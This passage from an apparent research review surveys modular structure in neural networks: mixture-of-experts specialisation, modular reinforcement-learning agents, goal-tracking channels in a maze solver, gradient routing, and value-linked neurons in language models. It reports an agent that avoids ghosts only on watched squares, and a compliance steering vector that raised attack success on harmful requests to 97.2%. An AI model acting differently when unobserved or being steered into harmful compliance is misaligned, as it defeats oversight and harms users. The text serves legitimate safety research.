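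The tests show that a physics subset is enough for physics. Wang and colleagues did not report how that subset does on history, or how the full model does on physics without the physics experts. The first result would show how specific the subsets are, and the second would be half of a double dissociation. Without these results, we can't rule out that several subsets contain copies of the same ability. Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-expert subset further on its own, then put it back in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but not to the subset's level when run alone, so the rest of the model interfered to some extent.

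The router's choices suggest a division by subject. Wang and colleagues clustered the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by how the router handled them. EMO's clusters had themes such as health, US politics and film reviews, while the standard model's were grammatical, such as prepositions and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a shorter account from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the model, describes a health article whose tokens almost all fall into EMO's health cluster. The standard model's largest cluster for the same article is possessives and definite articles. Training pushes tokens from one document toward the same experts, so we would expect them to cluster together. It is more informative that separate documents on the same subject also cluster together, because the training did not indicate which documents were alike.

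### Labels instead of documents

In earlier methods, researchers chose what each expert would specialise in. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. It used the multilayer perceptrons from the three copies and the original model as the four experts of an MoE, averaged the attention weights, and then trained the whole model on all the data. The MoE averaged 47.9 over five areas, compared with 40.7 for the original model and 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data.

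The experts only partly kept their assigned specialities after joint training. The router sent school maths problems mostly to the code expert and the generalist, but used the maths expert more for harder competition problems. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues left out load balancing, the router almost stopped using the code expert and relied on the maths expert for all kinds of task. An expert's training data is therefore a poor guide to its later role if the router can still change. The researchers did not test any of the experts alone in the finished model.

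*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training because it is meant for organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model and trains one new expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the public expert and frozen attention layers. These frozen parts serve as a shared anchor. Because every new expert learns to work with them, the experts can later be combined into one model. Each expert also has its own row of the router's matrix, which starts out as the average embedding of the organisation's documents. A version trained without the shared anchor averaged 38.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 46.7 for the full method before any further tuning of the router.

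With that tuning, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary MoE trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, which let it see as much data as FlexOlmo had. Keeping the experts apart thus lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best alternative, so it is worthwhile only if one needs the separation.

FlexOlmo also comes closest, among these studies, to ablating a single module. Removing the news expert from an eight-expert model lowered the quality of its news writing and barely affected unrelated tasks. This was a mild test, however, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing and the combined model only 80.7. Removing the code expert would have been a stronger test, because the public model scored 1.1 on code and the combined model 17.2.

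*Expert Divergence Learning* puts the labels into the loss and leaves it to training to decide which experts serve which domain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, average the router's probabilities over all the text from each domain in a batch. For every pair of domains with averages p and q, they add the term

−log(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), with m = (p + q)/2

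KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the sum inside the logarithm is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If two domains both split their tokens 90% and 10% between two experts, the divergence is 0 and the penalty is very large (a small constant keeps it finite). If one domain reverses that split, the divergence is about 0.37 and the penalty falls to about 1.

With 49 topic labels, a model with 15 billion parameters averaged 36.65 on seven benchmarks, against 35.59 for a standard MoE. With three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics) it averaged 36.34. Unlike EMO, which lost a little accuracy, this method gained a little, but it needs a label for every document. To measure specialisation, Li and colleagues shuffled the router's rows in one layer at a time, which sends tokens to the wrong experts. This generally did more harm to the models trained with the new loss.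 Their experts were therefore harder to interchange, but the test doesn't show that they specialised by topic, because swapping experts for nouns and verbs would also do harm. Li and colleagues did not try to run a subset of the experts by itself.

### A signal without labels or documents

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, used neither labels nor document boundaries. Their loss rewards the mutual information between tokens and experts:

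I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

H is entropy, which is 0 when one expert has all the probability and highest when all experts have equal probability. The first term rewards even use of the experts overall, and the second rewards a confident choice for each token. Attention heads are also modules that a router selects, although all the heads in a layer share some of their weights.

Shen and colleagues trained ModuleFormer further on Python code, using a loss that concentrated the work on fewer experts. They could then remove 40 to 50% of its parameters without lowering its score on programming problems. They compared this with removing whole layers but did not prune a standard MoE the same way. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found that it did no better than a standard MoE, and that performance dropped severely once fewer than 40% of the experts remained. They were testing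 a rival to their own method, but the 40% figure agrees with the original results.

A proof in Li and colleagues' paper suggests why the reward might not be enough. They show that what they call total divergence (I) is the sum of how much routing differs between domains and how much it differs between tokens of the same domain. ModuleFormer rewards the total, so a model with one expert for nouns and another for verbs can score as well as a model with one for law and another for biology. *Expert Divergence Learning* uses labels to increase the divergence between domains. EMO limits how widely routing can vary within a document, so the main way to use all the experts is to route different documents to different experts.

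### What the modules have in common

Deleting 112 of EMO's 128 experts in every layer leaves all the attention layers and the shared expert in place. Every subject depends on these parts, and the subset tests cannot measure how much they contribute. FlexOlmo's experts also share their attention layers, and *Branch-Train-MiX* merges attention into a single set of weights. The modules are therefore groups of experts that can work without each other but still need the common parts.

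These shared parts may matter more for behaviour than for knowledge. *Train separately, merge together*, from the Ai2 team behind FlexOlmo, trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety on top of a finished chat model. Reinforcement learning did not raise the reward when all the shared parameters were frozen, as they are in FlexOlmo, so the team had to let it change the attention layers too. For tool use, which needed only example answers, unfreezing the layers that read in and write out tokens raised the score from 20.3 to 46.4. The team then averaged the different versions of the shared parameters, with little or no measurable loss. Adding the experts for tool use and safety did not make the model worse at mathematics or code.

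Of all the parts in these models, the safety expert comes closest to having its own value. But it learned from example answers, and the project tested the combined model on safety benchmarks. A part can supply safe answers without ranking outcomes, and nobody checked whether removing the safety expert would change what the model prefers in unfamiliar situations. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off EMO's experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, but they did not test this, and it would remove knowledge of a subject rather than a goal.

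The other experiments measured knowledge and skill. EMO's signal seems badly suited to separating goals, because documents with opposite aims often have the same subject. A cigarette advertisement and a health warning would probably use similar pools of experts. To separate goals, the training signal would have to distinguish texts or actions by their aims. Some experiments with gradient routing do this by letting chosen data update only chosen parameters.

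## Separate goals inside reinforcement-learning agents

Goals are easier to isolate in reinforcement learning than in models trained on text, because the researcher decides what earns the agent a reward. Some researchers have used this control to build agents with separate goals. Others have studied a network trained on a single reward that seems to have acquired two goals.

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows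 its policy. Many agents learn these values and usually take the action with the highest one.

An agent with several needs can still have a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that the state can include whatever changes the drives' relative importance. The fact that an agent has several needs therefore doesn't show whether it has separate parts for them.

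### Four needs, one network or four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated agent four internal levels to maintain, comparable to an animal's water or glucose. The agent moved around a grid with four resources concentrated at the corners of a square. It could see its own four levels and the resources in the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Standing on a resource raised the matching level while the other three kept falling. The agent had to learn within a single run of 30,000 steps.

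One version, the monolithic agent, was a single network with a combined reward. Its total drive was

D = √(Σᵢ dᵢ⁴)

where dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, and its reward at each step was the amount by which D fell. The modular version had four networks. Each saw everything the monolithic agent saw, but its reward was the fall in dᵢ² for one level only. The two versions had about the same number of parameters, 1.09 million.

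To choose a move, the modular agent added up the four networks' values for each action and took the action with the highest total. Suppose there are only two modules and three possible moves:

| Module | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The agent goes to the middle, which neither module ranks first. The middle would have received no votes if each module had voted only for its top-ranked move.

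By the end of training, the monolithic agent kept its levels close to their targets, but it needed a period of random exploration first. Dulberg and colleagues started both agents with entirely random moves and reduced the share of random moves to 1% over a period that they varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with any of them. Even with a single step, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one module's values provides exploration for the others. When the food module's values dominate, for example, the agent visits places that the water module's values would not have led it to, and the water module learns from those visits.

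The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, while the monolithic agent first overshot its targets. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value new to both agents. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the change disrupted the monolithic agent's levels, which did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues favored the monolithic agent in one respect by choosing the discount factor that suited it best, 0.5. But the two agents had different objectives. If two levels are 4 and 3 away from their targets and the other two are on target, the monolithic agent earns 5.6 for reducing the first distance to 3, or 1.9 for reducing the second to 2 instead. The modules' rewards for the same improvements are 7 and 5. The monolithic agent's combined formula therefore puts much more weight on the level furthest from its target.

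This difference may explain much of the robustness result. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target and adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root. If another level then moves from 2 away to 1 away, D falls by only 0.03, compared with 3 if all the other levels were on target. By the published formula, the monolithic agent lost nearly all its reward for looking after its remaining needs, while the modules' rewards for those needs stayed the same. The test is evidence against that way of combining needs, but weaker evidence against using one network. A monolithic agent rewarded for reducing the plain sum of the dᵢ² would have been a fairer comparison.

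A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a wider range of environments and finds that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes this to the exploration that modules provide and to more efficient representations.

### When a sum of modules equals a single agent

Sometimes the modules' summed values are exactly those of a single agent. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that this depends on how the modules learn. Assume that the modules' rewards add up to the total reward r and that all modules use the same γ. Under a learning rule called Sarsa, module j adjusts its value toward

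rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the whole agent takes there. Adding this up over all the modules gives r + γQ(s′, a′), the target for a single agent with the total reward. The modules then lead to the best policy for the agent as a whole.

Q-learning, the rule that Dulberg and colleagues used, replaces Qⱼ(s′, a′) with the highest value that module j assigns to any action in s′. This would be correct if module j alone determined all the later actions, but it shares control with the other modules. The sum of the modules' separate maximums is at least as high as the maximum of their sum, and usually higher when the modules assign their highest values to different actions.

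This can leave the agent waiting forever. Suppose the agent in the example can also wait one step and then face the same choice, with γ = 0.9. The food module's value for waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, based on the agent going left next. The water module's value is also 9, based on the agent going right. Waiting scores 18 and the middle scores 12, so the agent waits, and it does so again at every later step. With Sarsa, both modules' values are based on the agent going to the middle next. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, less than 12, so the agent moves at once.

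In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such a state an attractor and compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty. Unlike the donkey, whose options are equally good, this agent stays put because it overestimates the value of waiting. In the example, the problem disappears at Dulberg and colleagues' discount factor of 0.5, because waiting is then worth only 10.

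A modular agent and an equivalent single agent behave the same way, so both go to the middle. They differ when someone intervenes on a module. Without the water module, the modular agent goes left, and without the food module it goes right, which is a double dissociation. Doubling the water module's values changes the sums to 10, 18 and 20, so the agent goes right although the facts about food and water are the same. *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals learn about several kinds of reward, also learns a separate value for each kind and combines them to guide behaviour. Such modules pass the tests of selective removal and ranking outcomes because their designers built them that way.

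Adding the modules' values also requires a common scale. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) used a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit settled on a worse policy. They also describe an earlier proof, based on Arrow's theorem about voting, that with three or more actions, no method of combining modules can have five desirable properties at once: handling every possible set of modules, respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant alternatives, ignoring the scale of each module's values, and keeping any one module from always deciding.

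Simpkins and Isbell's solution was an arbitrator that learns which module should choose the action in each state. Rescaling the modules' rewards then did no harm. But the arbitrator needs its own reward, which they based on the rabbit's overall success, so the agent again has a single overall goal, now held by the arbitrator. In an ordinary network trained on one reward, that reward determines from the start how much each concern counts against the others. Separate parts of the network could still handle different concerns, but training would adjust those parts to each other.

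### A maze solver with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that nobody designed to have more than one goal. Another team had trained it to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for each success. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes an image of the maze and outputs a probability for each move. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earned nearly the same reward.

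Mini and colleagues moved the cheese elsewhere and examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network pursued the cheese less often when any of the three distances was greater. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Shard theory describes this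 kind of pattern.

They also suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the network pursue it, because the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice even when the number of steps was held constant. The evidence for this is thin, since leaving that distance out reduced predictive accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its effect was zero in three and reversed in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. A single preference for cheese near the corner might produce some of the same choices as two competing goals, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone how many goals the network has.

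### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues therefore examined the network's internal activity. About halfway through the network, this activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They inspected the channels visually and found eleven that were active at the location of the cheese.

They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

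A second measure, the average change in move probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes, separated the cases less clearly. The change was 1.26% when the replacement came from a random maze and 0.88% when it came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Replacing eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by 0.5 to 0.6%. The original eleven channels seem to carry information besides the cheese's location that affects the agent's moves, although Mini and colleagues note that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects.

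Next they set one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer, in a channel labelled 55, to a high value by hand. This often made the network go to the matching place in the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the probability of each correct move on the direct route. The geometric mean was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are probabilities per step, not rates of arrival. At 0.647 per step, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is about 1.3%, though the network can also arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

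Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the goal representations as redundant and distributed. The eleven channels are a fairly small part of the layer's 128, but they are not a complete module for pursuing cheese.

They also calculated a "cheese vector", the layer's activity with the cheese present minus its activity without it. Subtracting this vector made moves toward the cheese much less likely in 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, so the two tendencies could be adjusted somewhat independently. This is not a double dissociation, because no intervention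 removed the pursuit of the corner.

### Belief about the cheese or desire for it

The eleven channels might encode where the cheese is rather than how strongly the network pursues it. Editing a channel that marks the cheese's location could then be like tricking a mouse into expecting food behind a door, which changes where the mouse walks without changing its hunger.

Some of Mini and colleagues' results support this interpretation. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector reduced a general desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding the vector should strengthen that desire. Adding it had no effect.

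However, belief and desire may not be separate in this network. Its only output is a move, and during training the cheese's location mattered only as a place to go. A signal that marks the location might therefore also work as an instruction to go there. The editing experiments fit this view, since the network headed for the marked place even when the maze contained no cheese.

But the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the edited location, just as it sometimes did when the cheese was real. The location signal therefore doesn't determine the choice by itself, and whatever weighs it against the corner would be a better candidate for a desire. Mini and colleagues suggest that the corner vector changes the priority of going to the corner. But they calculated it by comparing the original maze with one whose path reached further into the corner, so it could also represent the existence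 of such a path. Neither vector, then, clearly ranks outcomes.

### Choosing which parameters learn from which data

Instead of searching a finished network for its goals, one can decide during training where each goal will be. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the updates that each example would normally cause. They replace a neuron's activity x with

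m·x + (1 − m)·stop(x)

The function stop passes on the value of x but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to x, so the mask m does not change what the network computes. It changes what the network learns by multiplying the gradient that flows back through the neuron. With m = 1, the weights that feed the neuron update as usual, and with m = 0, they get no update from this example through that path. A developer chooses a mask for each kind of data. For instance, the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) would let medical texts train one half of a layer and legal texts the other, although both halves would still process every text.

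In their first demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They masked the gradients so that the digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, and added an L1 penalty. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without the masks, a network trained on only one set of digits can reconstruct the other set well, so this separation does not come from the data alone.

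### Diamonds and ghosts

Another experiment applied gradient routing to goals. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the episode ended when it reached either one. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the training signal showed which of the two it had reached only if that square was under oversight. Otherwise, the signal showed only that it had reached one of them. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could behave well on those squares and not on others.

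Cloud and colleagues used ordinary training to teach an agent with a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a diamond or any unidentified square. The agent learned to avoid ghosts when it was under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts when it wasn't.

For gradient routing, they used a policy with two small networks, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a gate Γ between 0 and 1 that mixed them:

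output = Γ · (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) · (ghost expert)

The reward was 1 for reaching either object. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, only the diamond expert learned from that episode, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favour that expert. Reaching a ghost under oversight trained the ghost expert in the same way. In all other episodes, both experts and the gate learned as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues set Γ to 1, which removed the ghost expert.

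The remaining policy went to diamonds even when no square was under oversight. With 5% of squares under oversight, it did about as well as the ordinarily trained agents did with 30%, and it did fairly well even with 1%. Both the masks and the gate were necessary. The experts did not specialise reliably without the masks. When a fixed, equal mixture replaced the gate, they specialised early in training, but on average the specialisation later faded.

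After the ablation, the agent almost never sought out ghosts, but it still walked onto one that lay on its shortest route to a diamond. This lowered its average return by about 0.2 compared with an agent trained on full information about a sample of episodes. Training had never penalised ghosts, so removing the part that pursued them made the agent indifferent to them rather than averse. A more capable agent might still cause the same harm after a harmful goal was removed, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

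The published scores cover only the removal of the ghost expert, which is half of the evidence needed for a double dissociation. Removing that expert took away abilities as well as a goal, because each expert received the whole state and had its own layers for locating objects and choosing a route.

### Absorption

It is surprising that labels for so few squares were enough, because most training episodes updated both experts. Cloud and colleagues explain this with an effect they call absorption. Once the labelled episodes have trained the ghost expert to reach ghosts, it also contributes to the agent's behaviour in unlabelled episodes. Learning the same thing elsewhere in the network would then improve the agent's reward less, so further learning about ghosts accumulates in the ghost expert.

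They found signs of the same effect in language models. In a model with 303 million parameters, they let predictions of the word "California" train only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The words most closely aligned with this dimension later included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", although they had restricted training only for "California". Changing the dimension's value made the model write about California and other states.

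Absorption requires all the parts to be active on the same example. If a router or a label sends each text to only one expert, another expert cannot use what the first has learned and may have to learn it again. Cloud and colleagues tested such a design on children's stories, trying to remove the model's ability to write about forests. When some of the forest stories had no label, removing the designated expert did not remove the ability, because the other expert had also learned from those stories. With incomplete labels, gradient routing worked better than both this design and leaving the labelled stories out of training, though it made the model somewhat worse at other stories.

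In a larger test, the removal was far from clean. Cloud and colleagues directed the training updates from 20 virology-related words to a chosen set of neurons in a 700-million-parameter model, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion initially harmed performance more on the text it was meant to spare. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two of the biology texts, which left the loss 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology. The selective effect appeared only after this retraining, and it was modest. It extended beyond the 20 words, since the increase on biology was still 0.17 when they excluded those words from the calculation.

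### Modules by design and modules found afterwards

The designer of a module knows its boundary in advance and can remove it without searching for it. Mini and colleagues found eleven relevant channels but still missed some of the network's responses to cheese. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers find and prune the parts responsible for it, and they suspect that such searches rarely find all the right parts. They aim to keep a few functions that matter for safety, such as deception, in known places, which would not require dividing the whole network into understandable parts.

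Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as working out the route to a ghost, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that route. Capabilities for good and bad purposes often overlap, as the skills of a security researcher and a hacker do, so removing one may damage the other. Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to isolate. But after a disposition is removed, the remaining ones have to govern the situations it used to handle, and may do so badly. Further training could fix this, but it could also bring the unwanted disposition back.

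The diamond and ghost experts could not test this expectation, because each combined a disposition with its own capabilities. The same was true of Dulberg and colleagues' modules, each of which was a complete network. A closer test would have two dispositions share perception and planning, then try to remove one without harming the other.

Designed modules also provide no evidence that ordinary training would produce similar ones. The maze solver is the most relevant of these experiments to that question, but its two goals had earned nearly the same reward during training and have no clearly separate parts. Dulberg and colleagues' monolithic agent would be a better candidate for study because it had four needs that often conflicted, a separate input for each need, and a single reward. Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that any separate parts would lie near the inputs. Dulberg and colleagues'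 2022 study compared the monolithic agent's behaviour with the modular agent's, but did not test whether the monolithic network contained separable parts for the four needs.

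## Neurons and directions tied to values in language models

Researchers knew which goals to look for in the maze solver and the grid agents because they knew what training had rewarded. A language model learns from text about a wide range of human concerns, so its training doesn't show them which values to look for. Most researchers therefore start with an existing list of human values and search the model for neurons or directions associated with each one. Amplifying or suppressing these can change the model's answers substantially. But a group of neurons or a direction is a module for one value only if removing it doesn't weaken the others, and few studies have checked this.

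### From a list of values to an intervention

The most common list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle. Neighbours such as Achievement and Power tend to go together, while opposites such as Achievement and Benevolence tend to conflict. The values fall into four groups: Openness to Change, Self-Transcendence (concern for others), Conservation (order and tradition) and Self-Enhancement (success and status).

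The researcher collects texts that express a value and texts that don't, and records the model's activity on both. The simplest way to get a direction v is to subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activity when the value is expressed) − (mean activity when it is not)

Steering adds a multiple of this direction, v, to the residual stream, changing the activity from h to h + αv. Researchers can also edit single neurons. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity, so amplifying the neuron adds more of that vector. Researchers then use a questionnaire, or a second language model as a judge, to measure how strongly the answers express the value.

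Steering one value can easily move others. Suppose the directions for Achievement and Power each have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5. Adding 4 units along the Achievement direction also moves the activity 2 units along the Power direction. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that papers on steering a single concept typically report only the effect on that concept.

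### A few neurons with a large effect

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, searched four models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters for neurons tied to Schwartz's four groups. They told each model to adopt the outlook of someone who holds a value, or of someone with the reverse outlook, and to answer questions about everyday situations. For each neuron they calculated

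δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts describing the value on which the neuron's total activity was positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the reverse. Neurons with δ of at least 3% counted as supporting the value, and those at −3% or below as opposing it.

To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues multiplied the activity of supporting neurons by 1 + 2δ and set any positive activity of opposing neurons to zero. If a supporting neuron is positive on 60% of the first prompts and 50% of the second, δ is 0.1 and the neuron's activity grows by only 20%. Silencing the opposing neurons may therefore account for much of the effect. To weaken a value, they swapped the two groups' roles.

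The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, scored from 1 to 5 by a judge model. The last two columns are for neurons chosen by an earlier method designed to find neurons tied to particular tasks.

| Value group | Strengthened | Weakened | Strengthened, earlier method | Weakened, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Self-Transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 2.55 |
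| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 3.85 | 2.00 |
| Self-Enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 3.88 | 1.30 |

In each layer of this model, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons (at most about 57) were value-related. Most were in the middle layers. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no substantial difference.

The 0.4% depends on the 3% threshold, which Su and colleagues chose because it kept the text fluent and the value scores fairly high. A lower threshold would include more neurons and shift the scores further, but make the text worse. The 0.4% is therefore enough for a large shift, but it isn't a count of all the neurons that carry information about values. The earlier method's neurons also produced 74% to 90% of the difference between strengthening and weakening, so the effect may not depend on one particular set, unless the two methods picked mostly the same neurons.

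### Values by default and on request

A model told to prioritise power may not use the same mechanisms as one that favours power unprompted. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models 26,334 real user queries, once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then subtracted average activations to get a default vector and a prompted vector for each value.

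The two vectors for each value pointed partly in the same direction. To find out what each contributed alone, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lay along the other. The table shows how much adding each vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores in English, averaged over the ten values. The questionnaire uses a 6-point scale, and a judge scored the free answers from 0 to 10.

| Vector added | Questionnaire | Free answers |
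|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

When the overlap between the two vectors was removed, the default vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept more than half. In free answers, what remained of each vector had about the same effect. Part of the prompted vector's advantage may therefore come from the model's readiness to give the answer it is instructed to give.

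Han and colleagues found direct evidence that the prompted vectors contain a general push toward compliance, not tied to any single value. For each of ten values, they subtracted the default vector from the prompted one. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average difference while giving it harmful requests and a prompt urging it to comply. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. The sorting step makes such a push likely, because an answer that expresses a value when instructed to has also followed an instruction.

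The neurons Su and colleagues found should be less affected by compliance, because both of their sets of prompts ask the model to play a role and the effect largely cancels out. But they were found only through role-play, so they may not be the neurons that shape the model's ordinary answers.

Han and colleagues also looked for neurons whose outgoing vectors lay close to the default and prompted directions. Amplifying neurons aligned with what the two directions share raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire score by 1.28 in English, compared with 0.66 for neurons specific to prompting and 0.03 for neurons specific to default expression. The shared neurons did not have this advantage in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An automated method for describing neurons found a recognisable connection to values in only 5.0% to 8.7% of the selected neurons, depending on the threshold. Most of them probably have several functions,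 so the direction is a more natural candidate for a module than the neurons are. The same was true in the recurrent networks whose tasks separated only by subspace.

### Effects on other values

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, came closer to an ablation test of separate values. They used 12 Chinese social values, including Patriotism, Equality, Justice and Rule of Law, and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each value they fed the model 6,000 dilemmas with two options and a rationale for the option that upholds the value. They then measured how often each neuron was active for each value, scaled the 12 frequencies to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

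H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

A neuron equally active for all 12 values has an entropy of log 12, about 2.48, and one active for a single value has an entropy of 0. Hu and colleagues kept the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text and the lowest 2% for Chinese. They chose these percentages, which therefore don't measure how common "value-specific" neurons are.

The researchers set the neurons for one value at a time to zero and asked the model what percentage of support it would give each option in 200 new dilemmas per value. The largest drops in support were mostly for the matching value. The study counted a success whenever the matching value was among the four largest drops, which is a lenient standard because, with 12 values, that would happen by chance a third of the time.

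Some of the damage affected other values. Justice and Rule of Law consistently affected each other the most, and they also shared many neurons. Neurons chosen with Chinese text had a stronger effect than those chosen with English text, but they overlapped more between values. For all 12 values, the option that violates the value in these dilemmas always offers a short-term or personal gain. A neuron that helps the model reject such gains could therefore affect support for several values.

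Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, call such side effects value leakage. In Llama-3-8B, steering toward Achievement with an existing method also raised Power, Stimulation and some values from other groups. To compare leaks, they divide the unintended increase in a value by the increase from steering toward that value directly. If steering toward Achievement raises Power by 10 points and steering toward Power raises it by 40, the leakage into Power is 0.25.

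Their own method edits only the neurons whose outgoing vectors most strongly support or oppose a value's direction. It leaked less on average than adding the whole direction, and most of the remaining leakage went to related values. Values are therefore somewhat more separable than whole-direction steering suggests. But the leakage measure counts only increases in other values, so a method that strengthened Achievement by suppressing Benevolence would score as free of leakage.

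Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, treat leakage between values as a good sign when it fits Schwartz's theory. They used an existing extension of his list to 20 values, placed these 18° apart on the circle, and predicted that the similarity between two values' directions would equal the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours should therefore have a cosine of 0.95, values a quarter-circle apart 0, and opposites −1. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best method's directions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with this prediction before instruction tuning and 0.33 after it. Methods whose directions followed the circle more closely also affected other values more as the theory predicts, strengthening compatible ones and suppressing opposing ones.

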